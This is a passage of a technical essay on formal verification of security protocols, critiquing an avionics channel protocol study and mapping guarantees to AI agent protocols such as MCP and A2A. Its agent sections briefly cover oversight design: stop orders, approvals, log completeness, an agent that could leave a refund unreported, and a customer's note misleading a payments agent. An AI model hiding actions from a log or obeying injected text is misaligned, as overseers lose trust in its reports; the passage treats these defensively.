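Tamarin, first published in 2013, works backwards from a violation. To prove agreement, it assumes a trace in which B commits to A and A has no matching run, then works out what must have happened earlier to make that possible, splitting the problem into cases. If every case ends in a contradiction, no such trace exists for any number of runs. If a case can be completed without contradiction, it is an attack. The splitting may never end, in which case a person has to help by proving intermediate results or choosing which steps Tamarin tries first.

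This help takes a lot of work. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (Cosler, Cremers and colleagues, 2026) collects figures from earlier projects. An analysis of WPA2, which protects Wi-Fi networks, took 12 person-months. A 5G analysis needed about 1,000 lines of Python to guide the search, and writing such strategies took several person-months. The alternative is to simplify the protocol until the tool can handle it, but a proof about a simplified protocol may establish less about the real one.

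FDR's advantage over these tools is that its search of a finite system will end, given enough time and memory. This makes it good for looking for attacks in an early design. An organisation that wants to rely on the absence of attacks needs either a proof for unlimited runs or an argument for why the small system is enough. Even a proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has an error. Delaune reports that researchers recently found an error in Tamarin's reasoning about exclusive-or, an operation that combines two strings of bits. The error came from an optimisation, and many analyses no longer finished when users switched it off. The developers have since revised the procedure.

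### Whom does the result assume to be honest?

Casper makes an exception for secrecy when the other party is the attacker. The same exception applies to authentication, although the formulas in the table omit it. Basin notes that the property counts as true whenever A or B is dishonest. A proof of agreement between the planning agent and the payments agent therefore does not cover any run in which the attacker has either agent's key.

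In Tamarin, the exception is part of the property. The analyst adds a rule that gives a party's private key to the attacker and records the event. The secrecy property then holds if either the attacker never learns the value or the attacker obtained the key of a party assumed to be honest. The exact wording matters. Tamarin's *Property Specification* includes an example for signed messages in which the exception applies only if the attacker got the key before the receiver accepted the message. With that wording, the guarantee still covers a refund that the payments agent accepted on Tuesday, even if a thief steals the planning agent's key on Wednesday.

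An analyst can also ask what survives the loss of a key. Forward secrecy means that an attacker who obtains the parties' long-term keys still cannot work out the session keys from their earlier conversations. Basin compares two protocols based on Diffie-Hellman. In one, the parties use their long-term keys only to sign the values g^X and g^Y, where X and Y are fresh random numbers. Stealing the signing keys later does not reveal X or Y, so old session keys stay secret. In the other, the long-term secrets U and V enter the session key itself, which is

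K = g^(VX + UY) = (g^X)^V · (g^Y)^U

An attacker who recorded g^X and g^Y and later steals U and V can compute K and read the old conversation.

Another such property is resistance to key-compromise impersonation. A thief with the payments agent's private key can pose as the payments agent. In some protocols, the thief can also use that key to pose as someone else to the payments agent, such as the approval service. This would be a serious weakness in an oversight service, because one stolen key would let the attacker both make a request and approve it. The analyst will detect this weakness only by checking whether authentication still holds after the key is stolen.

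### What if the cryptography is weaker than the model?

The tools share the Dolev-Yao assumption that nobody can break a cipher or forge a signature, which Delaune calls perfect cryptography. This lets them search for attacks without number theory, but real algorithms can have weaknesses that the symbolic model omits.

In the usual symbolic model, for example, two different texts never have the same hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text of any length. For some older hash functions, people can construct pairs that do. Parties normally sign the hash instead of the whole text, so a signature on one text of such a pair is also valid for the other. The model cannot contain this attack because it has no rule for making the pair.

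Dax's doctoral thesis, *Advancing Security Protocol Verification* (Saarland University, 2025), replaced these idealised symbols with more realistic ones. It sets out a hierarchy of properties a hash function may have or lack, and extends Tamarin to analyse protocols under different assumptions about them. It does the same for authenticated encryption, which hides a message and detects changes to it, and for key encapsulation, a way of sending a new shared secret under someone's public key. With the refined models, Tamarin automatically found known and new attacks on real protocols. Delaune mentions similar work on mix-nets, which shuffle encrypted votes so that nobody can trace them to voters. That work led to attacks on several electronic voting protocols.

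So the assumption does hide attacks, and researchers can relax it only for weaknesses that somebody has described. The computational model instead treats messages as strings of bits and bases its proofs on the difficulty of particular mathematical problems. It makes weaker assumptions about the cryptography, but its proofs are harder to automate, and they also fail if the problem they rely on turns out to be easy.

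The second part of the thesis analyses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a widely used industry standard that nobody had formally analysed before. Devices use it to set up secure sessions and for attestation, which means giving signed evidence of, for example, the software they run. The model was one of the largest built in Tamarin at the time, and it revealed a severe authentication flaw that allows what Dax calls a mode-switch attack. The flaw came from the protocol's logic, not from imperfect hashes or ciphers. The model had to be large enough to cover more than one mode, because an attack that moves between two modes cannot appear in a model of either alone. The thesis's proposed fixes are now in both the specification and the reference software.

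The assumption of perfect cryptography was also challenged on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, Anthropic, 2026). According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematical principles and are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies reported the findings to the US government and are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027.

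The statement leaves out which algorithms are affected, how much computing an attack would take, and whether it would expose messages, allow forged signatures or both. The companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. An outsider therefore cannot tell which protocols, if any, now rest on a false assumption.

A symbolic proof shows that a protocol is secure if the cryptography behaves as the symbolic model assumes, so the proof remains valid even if a particular cipher is broken. But if an attacker can forge signatures made with some algorithm, S_A(M) is no longer evidence that A signed M, and every agreement property that depends on it fails for systems that use that algorithm.

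Replacing a weak signature algorithm with a strong one restores the assumption without changing the symbolic model. A new key exchange may change the model, because NIST's post-quantum standard for establishing keys uses key encapsulation, and a protocol that now relies on Diffie-Hellman may have to send different messages to use it. Each protocol whose messages change has to be checked again. Dax's case studies include a post-quantum variant of SPDM, which suggests that such checks are feasible.

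### Does the model describe the right protocol?

A proof about a protocol does not cover the program that implements it. A programmer can take a verified design and forget to check the signature, draw the nonces from a predictable source, or leave out the labels that prevent type-flaw attacks. None of these mistakes appear in a model that describes only the design.

The model itself can also be wrong. One common error makes the protocol impossible to run, for instance because a party waits for a message in a format that no other party sends. No party ever commits in such a model, so every agreement property holds. Examples in Tamarin's manual include a check for this error, an extra property named "executable" that holds only if a message is sent and received in at least one trace. A model can pass this check and still misrepresent the protocol.

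Writing a model takes expertise that few developers have, and researchers are now using AI for parts of the job. Cosler and colleagues applied it to the search for proofs. Their system adapts the method of AlphaZero, the program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. A neural network estimates which of Tamarin's possible next steps are promising, and a tree search explores them. The network then learns from every part of a proof that the search completes. On 16 case studies, the system found more proofs automatically than Tamarin's standard search. Its proofs were also shorter than those from the standard search or expert-written strategies.

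An unreliable neural network is acceptable here because Tamarin checks the finished proof. Bad predictions make the search take longer or fail, but they do not produce a false proof.

Writing the model has no such safeguard. Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MASTA*, built a system of three AI agents that turn a description in ordinary prose into a Tamarin model. One agent writes the protocol rules, another writes the security properties, and a third reads Tamarin's output and decides who should fix what. Xiao and colleagues tested it on 10 protocols and 139 variations of them. In 101 variations they had changed the messages without harming security, and in 38 they had planted a flaw. They compared MASTA with three general coding agents, scoring each from 0 to 1:

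| System (language model) | Steps match the expert's model | Properties match | Verdicts match | Harmless changes captured | Planted flaws detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASTA (Qwen 3.5-plus) | 0.829 | 0.699 | 0.567 | 0.745 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode (Qwen 3.5-plus) | 0.762 | 0.430 | 0.526 | 0.668 | 0.866 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 0.724 | 0.643 | 0.594 | 0.758 | 0.753 |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 0.615 | 0.586 | 0.534 | 0.757 | 0.961 |

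MASTA took an average of 21 minutes per task, far less than the person-months above, but the benchmark includes only protocols that Tamarin can verify by itself within ten minutes. The perfect score for planted flaws is the most striking result, but a flaw counted as detected if Tamarin reported a violation of at least one property that the flaw should break, even if a mistake in the generated model caused the violation.

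The scores for matching verdicts are more sobering. They compare Tamarin's results for the generated model with those for the expert's model, with points taken off for suspiciously short proofs, which can mean the protocol never ran. No system reached 0.6, and on one protocol all four scored below 0.1. Newer language models will probably do better. Some of the benchmark's protocols have public models that the AI may have seen in training, which would push the scores up.

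Even a better score would not show whether a model of a new protocol is correct. The benchmark could mark the models only because an expert had already written correct ones, and a new protocol has none to compare against. A proof based on a wrong model can be valid but fail to cover the property that matters. Suppose someone models the refund protocol and asks for injective agreement on the two nonces, as in the Needham-Schroeder file, but forgets the amount, which the protocol sends outside the signature. Tamarin may well produce a valid proof of that property, even though an attacker could still change £80 to £8,000.

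## What did the avionics study check, and what did it assume?

Akram, Markantonakis and colleagues (2016), in *An Efficient, Secure and Trusted Channel Protocol for Avionics Wireless Networks*, designed a protocol for devices inside an aircraft and reported that Casper/FDR found no feasible attack on it. The paper includes a Casper script, so readers can compare its claims with the properties in the script.

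Aircraft makers have good reason to want fewer wires, since wires and connectors make up 2–5% of an aircraft's weight. A link with a backup needs a second set of wires along a separate route, and rewiring a finished aircraft is expensive. Akram and colleagues cite an International Telecommunication Union report that says radio could replace roughly 30% of the wires. Radio can also reach sensors on moving parts, such as the landing gear. A companion paper, *Security and Performance Comparison of Different Secure Channel Protocols* (Akram, Markantonakis and colleagues, 2016), adds that a radio backup is less likely than a second wire to fail for the same reason as the original wire. The proposals to use radio concern non-critical functions.

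An attacker can hardly reach a wired network inside an aircraft, let alone add a device to it, but anyone within range of a wireless network can listen to it and perhaps alter its messages. Encryption and signatures deal with part of this problem, but they don't reveal whether someone has tampered with a device that still has its keys, or has put a scrapped device back into service. The researchers therefore wanted each device to prove both its identity and the state of its software.

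### How a device reports its software

The second proof comes from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a tamper-resistant component that records what a machine loads when it starts. The record consists of hashes in a set of registers, all of which start at zero. To add a component X to a register, the TPM computes

new value = H(old value, X)

where H is a hash function. After two components the register contains H(H(0, X₁), X₂). A change to either component, or to their order, gives a different result. Software that loads later can add to the register but cannot put back an earlier value.

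Each stage of the start-up measures the next one before running it. The first piece of start-up code measures itself and the rest of the basic start-up software, then the circuit board's settings, then the firmware and its settings. The operating system loader comes next, followed by the operating system and finally the applications. If someone has replaced the operating system, the unmodified loader records the replacement's hash before the replacement can run and interfere.

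The TPM, which Akram and colleagues compare to a witness, keeps a record but doesn't evaluate it. When another device requests the record, the TPM signs the register values with a key that never leaves it, and the other device compares them with a list of values it already trusts. Every legitimate software update changes the values, so somebody has to update the lists too.

A correct report is evidence of what the device loaded, but weaker evidence of what the device is doing an hour later. The paper still treats it as confirming that the other device is working in a secure and reliable state. Its plans for future work are more cautious and include hardware that protects software while it runs.

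### The three messages

Before the protocol can run, whoever sets up the network gives each device its partners' public keys, the public keys of their TPMs, and the register values each partner should report.

A is the device that starts the run, and B is the other device. N_A and N_B are nonces, and g^a and g^b are Diffie-Hellman values. S_B(...) is a text signed by B, as before, and T_B(...) is a text signed by B's TPM. A device uses the new session keys to encrypt the part in curly brackets and protect it against alteration.

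1. A → B: A, B, N_A, g^a, request for B's state, cookie
2. B → A: B, A, N_B, g^b, {S_B(data), T_B(state of B, N_A, N_B)}, request for A's state, cookie
3. A → B: {S_A(data), T_A(state of A, N_B, N_A)}, cookie

After message 1, B can compute the shared secret k = g^(ab) mod n, where n is a public prime number. B derives an encryption key from k, the two nonces and the number 1, and an integrity key from k, the two nonces and the number 2. A computes the same keys after receiving g^b and N_B in message 2, and can then decrypt the part in brackets.

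B signs a hash of both names, both Diffie-Hellman values and both nonces. An attacker in the middle cannot substitute another Diffie-Hellman value without invalidating the signature. Because the hash includes A's name, nobody can pass the signature off as part of B's conversation with a third device. The nonces in the TPM's report stop a device from answering with a clean report that it saved before someone changed its software. Message 3 gives B the corresponding assurances about A.

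The cookie is a hash of N_A, g^a and the names. It identifies the session and, according to the paper, gives limited protection against attempts to overload a device with requests.

Devices run the protocol only while the aircraft is stationary on the ground, which they confirm from evidence such as location and weight on the wheels. The resulting keys last for one flight. If a device restarts in the air, it reads its keys back from storage instead of running the protocol again. Each device keeps two copies on separate storage media, because losing both would cut it off until landing.

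### What the script contains

*A Survey on Authentication and Key Agreement Protocols in Heterogeneous Networks* (Aiash, Mapp and Lasebae, 2012), which also uses Casper, lists the eight parts that an input file normally has. The avionics script, printed as an appendix, has six of them. It lacks the free variables and the protocol description, so it does not contain the three messages. Casper cannot produce a model without the missing parts, so the researchers must have run a longer file. A reader cannot repeat their check from the printed script or see how they represented the signatures.

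The printed part has other problems. Each process definition takes six parameters, but the system section supplies only five. The attacker's initial knowledge lists one device's name twice and omits the other's. The responder's process is called "READ2ONDER", which is what "RESPONDER" becomes if someone replaces every "SP" with "AD2", the paper's name for one of the devices. Other leftover names include "SC" and "U". The group had earlier published a similar protocol for devices with limited resources, and probably adapted an older script, perhaps one for smart cards.

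The paper lists five things that the tool evaluated. The printed specification supports them unevenly:

| What the paper lists | What the printed script contains |
|---|---|
| The run is fresh and both devices are alive | `Aliveness` in both directions, with no time limit |
| Only the two partners know the key | `Secret` for the initiator's key |
| The devices authenticate each other and are both assured of the key | `Agreement` on the key, for the responder only |
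| Long-term keys are not compromised | No corresponding line |
| An intruder cannot work out the identities | `Secret` for a value U that the script never gives a type or value |

The third row matters most. The `Agreement` line assures the responder that the initiator was running the protocol with it and has the same key, but no line gives the initiator the same assurance about the responder. The initiator gets only aliveness and secrecy. Aliveness would hold even if the responder had been talking to a different device, and secrecy doesn't show that the responder has the key.

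This gap in the published evidence may not reflect a flaw in the protocol. B's signature in message 2 covers everything the two devices need to agree on, so the missing property probably holds. The longer file may also have included it. But Needham-Schroeder also looked convincing in both directions before Lowe found an attack on it.

The system is also the smallest possible, with one initiator and one responder that each run the protocol once. Because the responder runs only once, the check could not test whether the agreement is injective. It also did not test what happens when one device takes both roles, the case that exposed one of the attacks on the Wide-mouthed-frog protocol. The paper offers no argument that the result extends to larger systems.

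### What the paper argues in prose

The paper sets 15 goals for the protocol. The researchers compared their protocol and twelve others against these goals and concluded that theirs met all 15. For most of the goals, they support this conclusion with a sentence or two of argument.

Some of these arguments are good. The protocol should have forward secrecy because its long-term keys only sign fresh Diffie-Hellman values. It should also resist key-compromise impersonation because someone who steals A's signing key still cannot sign as B. The printed script tests neither claim because its attacker starts with only its own private key.

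The privacy argument is separate from the `Secret` line for U. It relies on the devices' names being random strings that do not reveal what a device does, because both names travel unencrypted in messages 1 and 2.

The paper's argument about partial chosen key attacks is less convincing. In such an attack, the party that contributes second to a key chooses its contribution to control part of the result. The paper argues that both devices contribute equally. But B receives A's nonce and Diffie-Hellman value before sending its own, which is the situation the goal describes, and the argument doesn't account for this order.

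The claim about trustworthy software also appears only in the prose. The script has no process for a TPM and declares the two state values as nonces, so in the model a state report is just another fresh value, and nothing distinguishes approved software from altered software. Attestation can be modelled formally. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a Tamarin model of a protocol in which a client application gives evidence about itself.

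### What the intruder could not do

Akram and colleagues describe an attacker who can pose as any entity in the network and read the messages, but who "cannot influence the internal process of an entity in the network". They exclude radio jamming because it threatens the channel's availability, not its confidentiality or integrity.

The third statement is the usual assumption about honest parties, and Casper makes it even if the analyst doesn't write it down. It is awkward here because the TPM is meant to detect devices whose internal processes somebody has changed, while the check assumes that no such device exists apart from the intruder. "No attack found" is therefore evidence about the exchange of keys between two sound devices, but not about whether the protocol would expose an unsound one.

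A year later, the group presented a version for drones that inspect parked aircraft and collect data from their sensors. The slides for *A Secure and Trusted Protocol for Enhancing Safety of On-Ground Airplanes* (Akram, Markantonakis and colleagues, 2017) again report that Casper/FDR found no attack, but this time they assume that the intruder cannot influence the internal process "of a TPM". This assumption is more reasonable because it doesn't rule out an attacker who controls the rest of the device. But it changes the result only if the model treats the TPM as a separate process and lets the attacker take over the software around it.

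The assumption that keys stay secret is harder to justify for drones, because an attacker can capture one and extract its keys physically, for example by causing faults in its circuits. To counter this, Akram, Bonnefoi and colleagues (2017) propose a tamper-resistant chip for each drone in *Secure Autonomous UAVs Fleets by Using New Specific Embedded Secure Elements*. *A Secure and Trusted Channel Protocol for UAVs Fleets* (Akram, Markantonakis and colleagues, 2018) builds on that chip and verifies its protocol with both Casper/FDR and AVISPA, another symbolic tool. The chip justifies assuming that the keys stay secret, but a symbolic tool cannot test whether the chip resists physical attack.

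Blazy, Bonnefoi and colleagues (2017), in *An Efficient Protocol for the Security of UAS Collected Data*, limited the damage from a drone's capture instead. Their drone encrypts each block of data with a different key and then deletes the key, so it no longer holds the keys to its stored data. They proved the protocol secure in the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as a source of random answers. They still had to assume the ground station was safe.

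### How fast was it?

Akram and colleagues tested the aircraft protocol on two Raspberry Pi computers connected by Wi-Fi. Setting up a channel took 4,582 milliseconds. They compared this with the companion paper's figures from the same equipment, which were 1,311 milliseconds for SSL (the forerunner of TLS) and 911 milliseconds for SSH (a protocol for remote logins).

The new protocol used 2,048-bit Diffie-Hellman values, 2,048-bit RSA signatures and 256-bit symmetric keys. The SSL and SSH tests also used 2,048-bit RSA keys. With these comparable public keys, the new protocol was about three and a half times slower than SSL and five times slower than SSH. With the smaller keys from the group's earlier protocol, it took 1,202 milliseconds, slightly less than SSL took with its 2,048-bit keys.

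Part of the difference comes from the software. The researchers wrote their version in Python, while Akram and colleagues note that professional developers wrote the SSL and SSH programs. The new protocol also has an extra step, in which each device signs a report on its state. The slowest protocol in the companion paper, Lowe's repaired version of Needham-Schroeder with a key server, took 14,448 milliseconds.

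The Raspberry Pi emulated the TPM, so the test did not measure a real TPM's speed and could not assess tamper resistance. A delay of four or five seconds may be acceptable before a flight, but it would noticeably slow an AI agent that opens a new connection for every tool call.

### Later checks in aviation

Other researchers have since checked aviation protocols more thoroughly. Blanchet (2017), in *Symbolic and Computational Mechanized Verification of the ARINC823 Avionic Protocols*, studied a standard that protects text messages between aircraft and the ground, such as clearances, flight plans and weather reports. One major airline was already using the standard's public-key protocol. Blanchet checked the standard's protocols with ProVerif and with CryptoVerif, a tool that produces proofs in the computational model. Both analyses covered an unlimited number of protocol runs.

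The study found that the protocol's main guarantees hold. Inside a secure session, it authenticates messages and keeps encrypted ones secret. But the protocol has no forward secrecy, because both sides compute their shared secret from long-term keys. For the same reason, an attacker who steals an aircraft's key can pose to that aircraft as any ground station. An attacker can also replay the ground's request to start a session, which ends the current session and may delay messages by up to two minutes.

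Blanchet's repair uses new Diffie-Hellman values for each session and signs them, and a CryptoVerif proof shows that it has the missing properties. The 2016 protocol has the same basic design, which makes its prose arguments about forward secrecy and key theft more credible, but the proof does not cover the 2016 protocol.

Honeywell, the standard's industry editor, agreed with the protection against replays but had reservations about the new key exchange. Old aircraft equipment might not generate good random keys. The existing design also lets investigators rebuild a session's keys after an accident and read the archived messages. With the repair, they could do this only if the ground station also archived its temporary keys. Anyone who wants a readable record of what AI agents told each other would face the same conflict with forward secrecy.

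Blanchet's models include only what happens inside secure sessions, so the proofs do not cover one weakness in the standard. If the two sides repeatedly fail to set up a secure session, the standard allows them to send messages unprotected. An attacker who jams the set-up can therefore read the messages that follow, or forge some. Blanchet recommended warning the pilot and the maintenance team when set-up fails, but Honeywell considered such warnings a matter for each implementer.

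In *Formal Security Verification of the Station-to-Station based Cell-attachment Procedure of LDACS* (2021), Mäurer, Gentsch and colleagues checked LDACS, a digital radio system for aircraft and ground stations, before its specification was final. They observed that fixes for newly found flaws rarely reach deployed aviation systems, and gave the ARINC823 replay as an example. Their Tamarin model covers unlimited runs and lets the attacker steal long-term keys and session keys. Tamarin proved mutual authentication through injective agreement, secure key establishment and forward secrecy. It also proved that the protocol can run to completion, so these properties don't hold merely because no run ever finishes.

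The protocol then changed, so researchers had to check it again. Mäurer and Grundner-Culemann (2022), in *Formal Verification of the LDACS MAKE Protocol*, verified a new three-message version. In *Post-Quantum Ready Key Agreement for Aviation* (2024), Tiepelt, Martin and Maeurer studied a variant that replaces Diffie-Hellman with key encapsulation. They proved by hand that a simplified version is secure in the computational model, then confirmed the result in Tamarin. They published the Tamarin code, so anyone can rerun that check, which is not possible with the 2016 script.

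Recent work on drones also drops the assumption that all devices belong to one closed group. *P3CDA* (2026) describes a scheme that lets drones authenticate across domains. It uses ProVerif to confirm that session keys stay secret and that authentication is mutual during registration, login and the move to another domain.

### How similar are aircraft devices and AI agents?

The 2016 protocol relies on devices knowing each other in advance. The shop's planning and payments agents can meet this condition because the shop can install each one's public key in the other. It cannot do this for a courier company's agent that it has never dealt with. The protocol for inspection drones is closer to the courier case, because a drone and an aircraft accept each other's keys based on certificates from aviation bodies. Agents could do the same if there were certifiers that everyone involved trusted.

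A single trusted organisation sets up the aircraft network and can tell every device what software to expect on the others. The refund involves at least two organisations, a shop and a bank. The bank may be willing to prove its identity to the shop, but it has less reason to tell the shop exactly what software its servers run, or to warn it before each update.

The assumption that software stays fixed is harder to carry over. The shop can freeze the payments agent's program, and even its language model if it runs the model itself. But the agent's choices also depend on text it reads after startup. A customer's note might lead it to pay the wrong account without changing any file that a TPM measures at boot. The intruder would then have influenced the internal process of a network entity, which the avionics study assumed could not happen.

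Agents also have no equivalent of the time on the ground. They open connections while they work, often in response to messages from strangers, and they may need to recover from a failure partway through a task.

The approval service is the most like an aircraft device. The shop can run it, install its key in the payments agent beforehand and keep its software fixed, as long as the service decides by written rules and not with a language model.

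## What guarantees do agents need, and how do current protocols supply them?

The refund involves connections between an agent and a tool, between two agents, and between an agent and an oversight service. Casper, ProVerif and Tamarin can check guarantees of secrecy and agreement, but agents also need some guarantees that are neither.

### From needs to formal properties

Before the bank's tool pays a refund, the bank needs to know that the payments agent asked for it with exactly this order number, amount and account, and that the bank hasn't already paid on the same request. The bank therefore needs injective agreement, with a time limit, on n, which consists of those details and a nonce. This means every Commit(tool, payments agent, n) needs its own recent Running(payments agent, tool, n). The payments agent needs agreement in the other direction, because otherwise an attacker could report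 a refund that the bank never made. The customer's account number and any credential the agent uses to call the tool should stay secret.

The planning agent and the payments agent need the same guarantees from each other, but they also pass authority along. The planning agent may hand on some or all of its authority to order refunds of up to £50, but no more. If s₀ is the set of actions that the shop permits and sₖ is the set that the last agent in the chain receives, the rule is

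sₖ ⊆ … ⊆ s₁ ⊆ s₀

The bank has to enforce this rule at the end of the chain, though it took no part in the earlier grants. Agreement between the bank and the payments agent doesn't cover those grants, so the two could agree on an £80 refund that nobody had the right to order. An analyst can still write the rule as a condition on all the parties' events, but then the model has to include those parties and the permissions they grant.

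Agreement doesn't make a statement true either. If the payments agent signs "refund completed", the planning agent can establish who made the claim and that nobody altered it, but it would have to check the bank's accounts to learn whether the money moved.

Agreement suits approvals well. When the payments agent accepts an approval of n, the approval service must have approved n, and one approval must not cover two refunds. Agreement also suits stop orders, provided each order names the task and contains a fresh value, so that nobody can halt legitimate work by replaying an old order.

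But agreement can't guarantee that a stop order arrives. It only restricts what an agent may accept, so an agent that never receives the order doesn't violate it. One workaround is to treat silence as refusal, as with approvals, and let the agent act only while it holds a permit that the service issued recently, for example in the last 30 seconds. The requirement is then a form of agreement, because whenever the agent acts, the service must have recently allowed it. However, this lets anyone who can jam the network halt the agent.

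Guaranteeing that a log is complete is harder than guaranteeing that its entries are authentic. Agreement between the agent and the log establishes that each entry came from the agent, but the property still holds if the agent orders a refund and doesn't report it, because there is no entry to check. Completeness requires a third party, such as a banking tool that makes payments only when given a receipt from the log, and even then the log covers only actions that go through such tools.

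| Connection | Guarantee wanted | Formal property |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and tool | The tool acts only on a call that the agent made, with the same details, once | Recent injective agreement |
| Agent and tool | The result comes from this tool and answers this call | Agreement in the other direction |
| Agent and tool | Nobody else learns the account number or the credential | Secrecy |
| Agent and agent | Requests and replies are genuine, unaltered and not repeated | Injective agreement in each direction |
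| Agent and agent | Authority never widens as agents pass it on | A condition on every grant in the chain, not on two parties |
| Agent and agent | A report of finished work is true | Neither; needs evidence from outside the exchange |
| Agent and oversight service | An approval covers this action and no other | Injective agreement on the action |
| Agent and oversight service | A stop order is genuine and fresh | Recent agreement on the order and the task |
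| Agent and oversight service | A stop order takes effect even if an attacker blocks messages | Recent agreement, but only if the agent needs a current permit to act |
| Agent and oversight service | The log is complete | Not agreement between agent and log; needs a third party that sees the actions |

### Tools: what MCP requires

MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth, a standard that lets a program use a service on a person's behalf without learning the person's password. An authorisation server checks with the person and issues a token, and the program presents the token to the service. In the July 2026 revision, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out, the exchange goes roughly like this:

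1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it and replies with directions to its authorisation server.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorisation server.
3. The client picks a random secret and opens the user's browser at the authorisation server. It passes along a hash of the secret and the address of the MCP server it wants to use.
4. The user approves, and the authorisation server returns a one-time code through the browser.
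5. The client exchanges the code and the original secret for a token, which it then sends with every request.

A thief who intercepts the code in step 4 can't redeem it without the secret. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to use this technique, known as PKCE.

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Implementations that offer it over the web "should" follow the specification, which is a strong recommendation rather than a requirement. In those that do, the client must name the intended MCP server when it asks for a token. The server must check that the token was issued for it, and must not pass the token on to any other service.

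Each of these rules adds a name whose absence an attacker with an account could exploit, much as Lowe added Bob's name to message 2. If tokens didn't name the server they were meant for, a malicious tool could take the token an agent sent it and use it at the bank. The newest rule covers a client that uses several authorisation servers. A malicious one may trick the client into sending it a code that an honest server issued. To prevent this, the honest server puts its name in the response, and the client compares that name with the one it recorded at the start. But authorisation servers only "should" include the name. If a server neither includes it nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds without the check.

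None of this applies to an MCP server that runs as a program on the user's own computer and communicates with the AI application through standard input and output. The server should take its credentials from its environment, such as the settings the application starts it with. Neither side proves its identity to the other through the protocol, so security depends on the operating system and on the user having installed the right program.

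Each MCP request can include the client's name, but this isn't evidence of identity because clients and servers report their own names and the protocol doesn't verify them. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) advises implementers not to rely on these names for security decisions. The protocol also leaves the handling of duplicate requests to the tool's developer. A request's identifier only has to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests. If the connection fails after the bank has paid and the payments agent tries again, the bank will pay twice unless it checks the order number itself.

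So the token is the main evidence about the caller, and it shows that somebody approved access for some client. Anyone who holds it can use it, and a thief's requests look legitimate to the server. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) describe plans to finish a specification for proof of possession, in which the caller must also prove it holds a private key tied to the token. They observe that MCP authorisation assumes a person approves access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud, act for an absent user or give narrower authority to sub-agents. According to the Model Context Protocol project's detailed roadmap, existing servers rely on long-lived tokens and API keys, which are long passwords for programs.

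An extension that became stable in June 2026 moves the approval from the individual to the employer. Carleton (2026) explains in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* that an organisation decides centrally which MCP servers its staff can use, and each user gets access to all of them with one login. This spares users a series of consent prompts, but an agent still gets access through the user's login.

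MCP also has a way to pause for a human decision. The Model Context Protocol project redesigned it in July 2026 so that a tool can return a question, such as a request for confirmation, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. Because the answer comes from the client, the bank would have to trust that the shop's software got it from a person. To have agreement with the approval service, the bank would need something like a signed approval from the service that names the refund.

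### Agents: what A2A declares and what it leaves open

An A2A agent's card lists the security schemes it accepts, such as API keys, OAuth tokens or mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires servers to reject requests with missing or invalid credentials, and forbids them to reveal that a task exists to a client with no right to see it. *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* requires HTTPS for all production traffic and recommends that clients check the server's TLS certificate. From these checks, the planning agent learns that it has reached the right domain name, and the payments agent learns that the caller holds a key or token issued to the planning agent or its owner.

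The planning agent has to read the card before it has any reason to trust it. *Card Signing*, in the documentation for the agent framework AG2, warns that someone who can alter the card can redirect calls to another host or remove an authentication requirement. A2A 1.0 therefore supports signed cards. Before signing, the publisher puts the card into a standard form, with fixed spacing and field order, so that copies with the same content produce the same signature.

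However, *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* says only that publishers may sign their cards and that clients should verify the signatures. In AG2, developers must enable signing and verification separately, so a shop may sign its card for clients that never check the signature.

A valid signature also does not rule out an impostor, who can sign a false card with another key. In the procedure that the Agentic AI Foundation describes, the verifier downloads the key from an address given with the signature. This helps only if the verifier has an independent reason to trust that address.

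A2A lets agents use message identifiers to detect duplicates but doesn't require it, so whether a payments agent achieves injective agreement depends on its developer. A2A also doesn't guarantee cancellation. A client can ask to cancel a task, but the task may have already finished, or the agent may not support cancellation at that stage. An overseer that needs a reliable stop order has to build one on top of A2A or revoke the agent's credentials.

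Version 1.0 of A2A lets an agent stop in the middle of a task and ask for authorisation. The request travels back along the chain of agents until it reaches somebody who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the specification deliberately doesn't define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If the payments agent gets permission to refund £80, A2A alone doesn't determine whether that permission also covers the next refund.

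### Certificates for programs

In mutual TLS, each side proves that it holds the private key for its certificate before they exchange any A2A messages. The documentation for certified, a tool that adds mutual TLS to A2A connections, contrasts this with API keys and ordinary tokens, which a compromised intermediary can steal and use in its own requests.

In a workload identity system, the computing infrastructure issues the certificates automatically. It checks which program is running and where, gives that program a short-lived certificate, and replaces the certificate before it expires. The best-known standard is SPIFFE, which the SPIRE software implements. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes combining workload identities with OAuth for AI agents, without inventing new protocols. The draft comes from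 people at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta.

A workload identity identifies the agent more closely than a user's login does, but it still identifies only a running program. The language model may run on another company's servers, and that company may replace the model without any change to the certificate. The certificate also doesn't cover the instructions that the model has read. If a customer's note misleads the payments agent, the agent's certificate, token and encrypted connection all remain valid.

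Each certificate also covers only one link. A typical MCP deployment involves more than a user and an application, and its trust relationships may cross several organisations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, wants every request to be traceable from the user through each intermediate server to the tool that acted. But most deployments have no equivalent of a stack trace for authorisation, according to CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026 the MCP security question everyone kept asking*.

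### Tokens that carry a chain of authority

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, designed a token that contains such a record. AIP stands for Agent Identity Protocol, and its full version is a chain of signed blocks:

- The person or system that starts the work signs an authority block, which lists the permitted tools, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and the maximum number of delegations.
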